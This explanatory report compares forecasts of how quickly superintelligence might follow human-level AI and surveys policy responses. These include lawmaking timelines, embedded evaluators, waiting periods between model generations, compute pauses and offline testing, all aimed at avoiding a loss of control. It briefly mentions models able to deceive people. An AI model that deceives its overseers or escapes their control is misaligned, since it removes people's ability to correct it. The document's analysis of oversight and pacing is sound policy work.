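| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13 | AI equals a typical person in most professions | AI greatly surpasses everyone in most professions | 10 percent within 2 years, 75 percent within 30 | AI reaches the start line |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents, 2023 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | AI is vastly better than people | 10 percent within 2 years, 60 percent within 30 | AI reaches the start line |
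| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | About 3 years, then under 1 more to superintelligence | AGI needs no new paradigm |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI does all AI research | More than 3 years of progress at the old pace | 60 percent within 1 year | Software improves without extra chips |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI does all the coding for AI research | Superintelligence | Just under 1 year | The assumed research speed-ups are right |
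| Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026 | AI does all the coding for AI research | Superintelligence | About 1 year (Kokotajlo) or 2 (Lifland) | AI reaches the start line |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | TED-AI | Probably under 1 year, from their probabilities | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

The table leaves out Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year because he was counting from November 2026, not from any level of AI ability. It leaves out the one-year figure from Davidson's recent simple model for the same reason.

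### Comparing like with like

Davidson's 2023 forecast of almost four years is longer than Kokotajlo's 2026 forecast of one year partly because it starts earlier. Davidson starts when AI can do a fifth of cognitive work, long before it can do all the coding, which is where Kokotajlo starts. If full coding automation came six months before AI could do every cognitive task, Davidson's estimate from that point to superintelligence would be at most about 18 months, which is between Kokotajlo's figure and Lifland's.

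The gap between the forecasters and the surveyed researchers widens when both intervals start from the same milestone. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) can do everything better than people, so it comes later than full coding automation. If superintelligence follows coding automation within a year, as Kokotajlo expects, it should follow HLMI within months. The median researcher gave only a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would follow HLMI within two years.

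Different definitions could explain part of the difference between a 10 percent chance and a median of about one year. HLMI includes physical tasks such as surgery and wiring a house, while the forecasters are mostly thinking about work at a computer. Being vastly better at physical tasks might require new machines as well as better software. But the definitions seem unlikely to explain all of the difference. The two groups also seem to disagree about whether progress would become explosive once AI does all AI research.

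Forecasts of arrival dates are comparable only if they assume the same conditions and use the same thresholds. Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, while the AI Futures Project thinks it likely. If his figure allows for a deliberate slowdown and theirs excludes one, they might hardly disagree. For example, a 60 percent chance of SAR in 2027 without a slowdown becomes 48 percent if there is a one-in-five chance of a slowdown that would prevent SAR that year.

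### Who revised, and on what evidence

Nobody has watched AI go from human level to superintelligence, so no forecaster has a track record of predicting how long it takes. Forecasters' accuracy on other questions is only indirect evidence of their accuracy on this one.

In 2023 the surveyed researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem. Three years later, OpenAI announced a solution to one. That was the most conspicuous miss in the field where AI improved fastest, so it doesn't prove that their other forecasts are nine times too long. But it is a reason to put less trust in their estimate of the interval between human-level and superhuman AI, which depends on AI doing difficult research.

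People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about what follows. In a 2025 forecasting exercise, participants' median date for HLMI was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Epoch AI found that participants who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the year about as well as those who expected it later.

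The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. *AI 2027* placed full coding automation in early 2027. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved these medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030, and made their TED-AI forecasts about a year and a half earlier. They cited faster growth in METR's time horizons and the usefulness of new coding agents. In November, Lifland moved his median for SAR from about 2030 to 2027.

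The expected length of the takeoff changed much less. Kokotajlo shortened that part of his forecast slightly in April. Nearly all the evidence that changed the group's forecasts was about how soon the takeoff would begin.

The November dates also depend on the method. The group's simpler calculations put SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. Its full model, restricted to histories that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. These dates span about 16 months, which is longer than Kokotajlo expects the whole takeoff to last.

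Mowshowitz thinks many people are only now making revisions they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. That is a fair criticism of people who ignored the companies altogether. But it was reasonable to wait for an outside check, because staff can badly misjudge their own speed.

Several of the forecasters who expect a shorter interval, such as Davidson and the AI Futures Project, use one another's work. Christiano and the AI Futures Project also revised their forecasts partly because of METR's assessment. If METR overestimated the acceleration at Anthropic, these forecasts are probably all wrong in the same direction, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

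People in this circle also worked on the surveys. Bostrom helped run the one Urban used, and told respondents that he would use it for *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, also wrote the notes on that book, and Kokotajlo has written for AI Impacts. But most of the thousands of researchers who answered are outside this circle, so their opinions are more independent. Portfolio notes, though, that the latest survey probably underrepresents staff of the leading AI companies, who are the most likely to have used the unreleased models.

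## What governments and companies could do in a short or a long interval

If superintelligence follows human-level AI within a year, most new laws will come too late to affect it, but if it takes 30 years, legislatures can pass a law, see how it works and replace it with a better one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares slow-moving political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

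### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, so lawmakers added them during negotiations. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

American states have been quicker. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect about a year after its introduction in January 2025. But its sponsor had introduced a stricter bill in February 2024, which the governor vetoed, so the whole effort took almost two years. New York's legislators introduced their RAISE Act in March 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

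Companies can act much sooner. In September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and six METR researchers had started by mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

| Step | Time it took | Possible in 3 months? | In 2 years? | In 15 years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators start work at Anthropic | About 1 month | Yes | Yes | Yes |
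| California's SB 53 | About 1 year | No | Yes | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 year 10 months | No | Barely | Yes |
| The EU's rules for general-purpose models | 5 years 3 months | No | No | Yes, with time for a second attempt |

Anthropic probably managed its step in a month partly because METR staff were already there, assessing its pace of research.

The table assumes that lawmakers start work on the first day of the interval, but they can't start until somebody notices that it has begun. The public learned of the acceleration at Anthropic about 13 months after it started. After a delay like that, a two-year interval would have about 11 months left, slightly less than California needed.

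In a three-month interval, governments could use only the plans and powers they already had. An official could order a data center to stop certain work if an existing law allowed it. Two years might be enough to pass emergency legislation or one simple law, but not to correct its mistakes. Fifteen years would allow ordinary legislation, new inspection agencies and treaties. Lawmakers would also have time to discover whether their first draft had left out the most important systems, as the EU's did.

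Progress might also be much faster at the end of the interval than at the start. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation of AI research, if *r*, the returns to research, stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed it down. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. If legislators began work on a law on the day of full automation and kept to New York's timetable, it would take effect four months after progress reached that speed.

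### Preparing in advance

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they imagine the last hundred years happening ten times as fast. In that version, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their decision would have been quite different and much riskier.

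People will think and negotiate at their usual speed, so faster technology would not simply make the same events happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest another comparison, in which technology develops as it did between 1925 and 2025 but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Their forecast relies on how fast AI labor is growing. They estimate that the number of chips available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year and the work each chip does grows tenfold, so AI labor grows about 25-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. If the two were equal one January, their total would be 13 times as large by the next, though the number of discoveries would grow by less.

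MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the resulting problems can't all be left to superintelligent advisers, because some will arrive before anyone has an adviser they can trust, and some solutions work only in advance. The clearest example is an agreement to share power. Before an intelligence explosion, no country or company knows whether it will come out ahead, so each has a reason to accept limits on the winner, who would have much less reason to agree afterwards.

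Their proposed preparations would take very different amounts of time. They want data centers and chip production spread across several democratic countries, which would take years to build. Removing rules that keep officials from using advanced AI might take months. They also want people to build AI tools for negotiation and decision-making, and to make sure that the politicians and executives in charge are competent and accountable. Lawyers could start work now on property claims in space and the rights of digital beings. They also want more people to understand what an intelligence explosion is, so that decision-makers have less to learn during one.

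Chan and colleagues argue that governments should give priority to finding out what is happening inside AI companies. They suggest requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers, which would help outsiders estimate *r*. Companies could also report how much AI contributes to their research, how quickly their algorithms improve and how they decide to use a new model more widely in-house. Existing reporting laws don't adequately cover AI that a company uses only for its own research, or don't specify which figures to report. Governments could also place inspectors inside AI companies, as American nuclear regulators do at power plants.

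Another of their priorities is being able to slow an explosion down. A government could require adequate safeguards before each further step, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. It could agree in advance with data center operators on how to pause particular research workloads. Some tests of automated researchers could run on networks with no outside connection.

They also want society to prepare for the effects. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to each person. Governments therefore need medical defenses before the threat appears, along with emergency plans for sudden job losses or a loss of control over AI.

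Many of these measures would be useful whether the interval is short or long. Reporting requirements would be a fairly small burden even if progress turned out to be slow. The power to stop research is riskier, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly written rule to slow every company except the one it favors.

### Slowing the loop

Amodei called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Studying their risks then would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) would greatly reduce the danger.

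His plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, though checking compliance would be hard.

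On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed principles for a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block a model that failed independent safety tests. The law would also require embedded evaluators and set safety thresholds that companies had to meet before going further. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

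The waiting period is the part that most directly targets the length of the interval. Suppose superintelligence is ten generations of models beyond human-level AI, and each generation takes a month to build and must help build the next. The interval would then last ten months. A 60-day wait before each model can help would stretch it to about 30 months, and a 90-day wait to about 40. That would be enough time to pass a law as quickly as New York did. The actual delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

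A fixed wait also matters more as research speeds up. A 14-day wait lengthens a two-month generation by about a quarter, but doubles the length of a two-week one. By Ord's reasoning in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, any fixed wait would keep growth from becoming infinite in finite time. But a 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year.

Governments could also limit experiment compute, for example by pausing research workloads as Chan and colleagues suggest. The effect would depend on how easily labor can replace chips. Suppose AI has multiplied research labor by 100, and a government then halves the chips available for experiments. Research slows by half if labor and chips are strong complements, but by only 29 percent in the Cobb–Douglas case with equal weights. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the government would have to cut those chips by 99 percent to cancel the effect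 of the extra labor.

The more software can improve without additional chips, the less effective a limit on chips is. Inspectors would also have to distinguish experiments from customers' work, because both can run on the same chips.

Christiano wants to go further than Amodei. HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* reports that in his November interview he urged companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to suspend some of their work on making AI more capable until they could ensure it was safe. He worries that US-China competition and research leaks could leave developers unable to stop even after they noticed the danger.

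Christiano said in September that fully automated research could produce more algorithmic progress in six months than people have made since the transformer was invented almost a decade ago, Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. At that rate, each week of delay would allow more than four months' worth of progress at the old pace.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects even a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

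### The case against slowing down

Noah Smith doubts that a slowdown would achieve much. He argues on Noahpinion that if AI can start an intelligence explosion after it reaches some threshold, it will reach that threshold sooner or later. Halving the pace of progress might delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it. Smith quotes Vinge's argument that the advantages of automation are so great that anyone who forbids it just lets someone else get it first. Smith thinks people could slow AI down if they were frightened enough, but not stop it.

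He also expects an intelligence explosion to outpace alignment research immediately. A superintelligent AI would then work out alignment for itself, and people would have no say in the result.

Smith and Amodei could agree on the dates and still disagree about the policy. Amodei asks for at most two extra years, and he thinks researchers could do a great deal with them. He has good reason to think today's models are worth studying, but he has no measurement of how much safer two years of study would make the next ones.

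Smith's arithmetic covers only a slowdown before the threshold. A waiting period between generations would still apply after the threshold, so it could lengthen the explosion as well as postpone it. People would then have some time to do alignment research during the explosion. Smith could reasonably answer that companies in a race wouldn't all obey the rule.

His other argument is that ordinary progress raises the same problems. AI's leap in mathematics since 2023, for example, doesn't count as an intelligence explosion, yet he expects the present pace to make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. The economic effects could be sudden too, because an industry often changes quickly once a technology becomes worth adopting. Electricity could have changed each factory quickly and still raised overall productivity slowly, because factories changed at different times.

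Smith is right that superhuman AI could be dangerous even if it arrived gradually, and most of MacAskill and Moorhouse's preparations would help in either case. But the pace affects how many chances people get to correct a mistake. Ord points out that an explosion may speed up AI's capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to respond. Five years of steady progress would leave time to pass several laws like California's, one after another.

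Smith also accepts that pacing might help alignment research keep up if progress is steady. He expects steady progress to produce superhuman AI anyway, so by his own argument pacing could still be useful.

Governments have been more worried about losing to a rival. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

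An intelligence explosion would make a lead more valuable. If research went ten times as fast, a country six months ahead would have a lead equal to five years of ordinary progress. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of such an advantage could provoke rivals into threatening or taking preemptive action. If people expect a shorter interval, they have more to gain from an agreement but also more to lose if the other side breaks it.

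Amodei shares some of this fear. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says he wants to protect the American lead by restricting sales of advanced chips to China and making models harder to steal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes. He would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it, because the answer would show whether Amodei opposes any pause or only a unilateral one.

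Elon Musk, whose company xAI also develops frontier models, endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. That would make it harder for outsiders to misuse them, but the companies could still use them for AI research, and the public would know less about how fast that research was progressing.

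Some people will also die waiting for a cure if a slowdown postpones it by a year. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Chan and colleagues agree that an explosion could bring medical advances forward by years or even decades.

People who favor a slowdown reply that a delayed cure still arrives, whereas Christiano expects a loss of control over superintelligence to be permanent. This reply is strong only if the delay makes that loss less likely. If Smith is right that alignment research can't keep up with an intelligence explosion no matter what happens beforehand, more people would die waiting for cures, and the slowdown would do little to prevent a loss of control.

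### What was in place by December 2026

Companies had adopted more of these ideas than legislatures had. Anthropic had its six METR researchers, and OpenAI had promised to admit evaluators too. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's evaluators only "somewhat embedded". He says the companies haven't given the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Mother Jones notes that company policy still determines what access groups such as METR get.

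Anthropic has also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei suggested for a law. In the ten-generation example, a 14-day wait would stretch the interval from ten months to about 15. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' article of the same title (2026).

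Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model, from November to at least January, to improve security and alignment. It said no safety incident had prompted the decision. Punto Informatico reports that the company had found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The United States also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

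Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI. Punto Informatico thinks one is more likely under the new Democratic majority, but Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Amodei wants any federal law to let states set stricter safety rules, and he opposes reducing companies' liability for harm.

Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points but doubts that mandatory risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and has a separate policy for its real decisions.

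Of these measures, only Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold clearly depends on how fast AI is improving. The 14-day wait applies to each new frontier model regardless of the pace of progress, and the hotline is for responding to incidents.

A legislature could pass a law now that would take effect only if an independent auditor found that progress had doubled. The law could work even in a three-month interval if the auditor reached a finding in time. But METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, and its estimate was still so uncertain that the company could plausibly have disputed whether progress had doubled.
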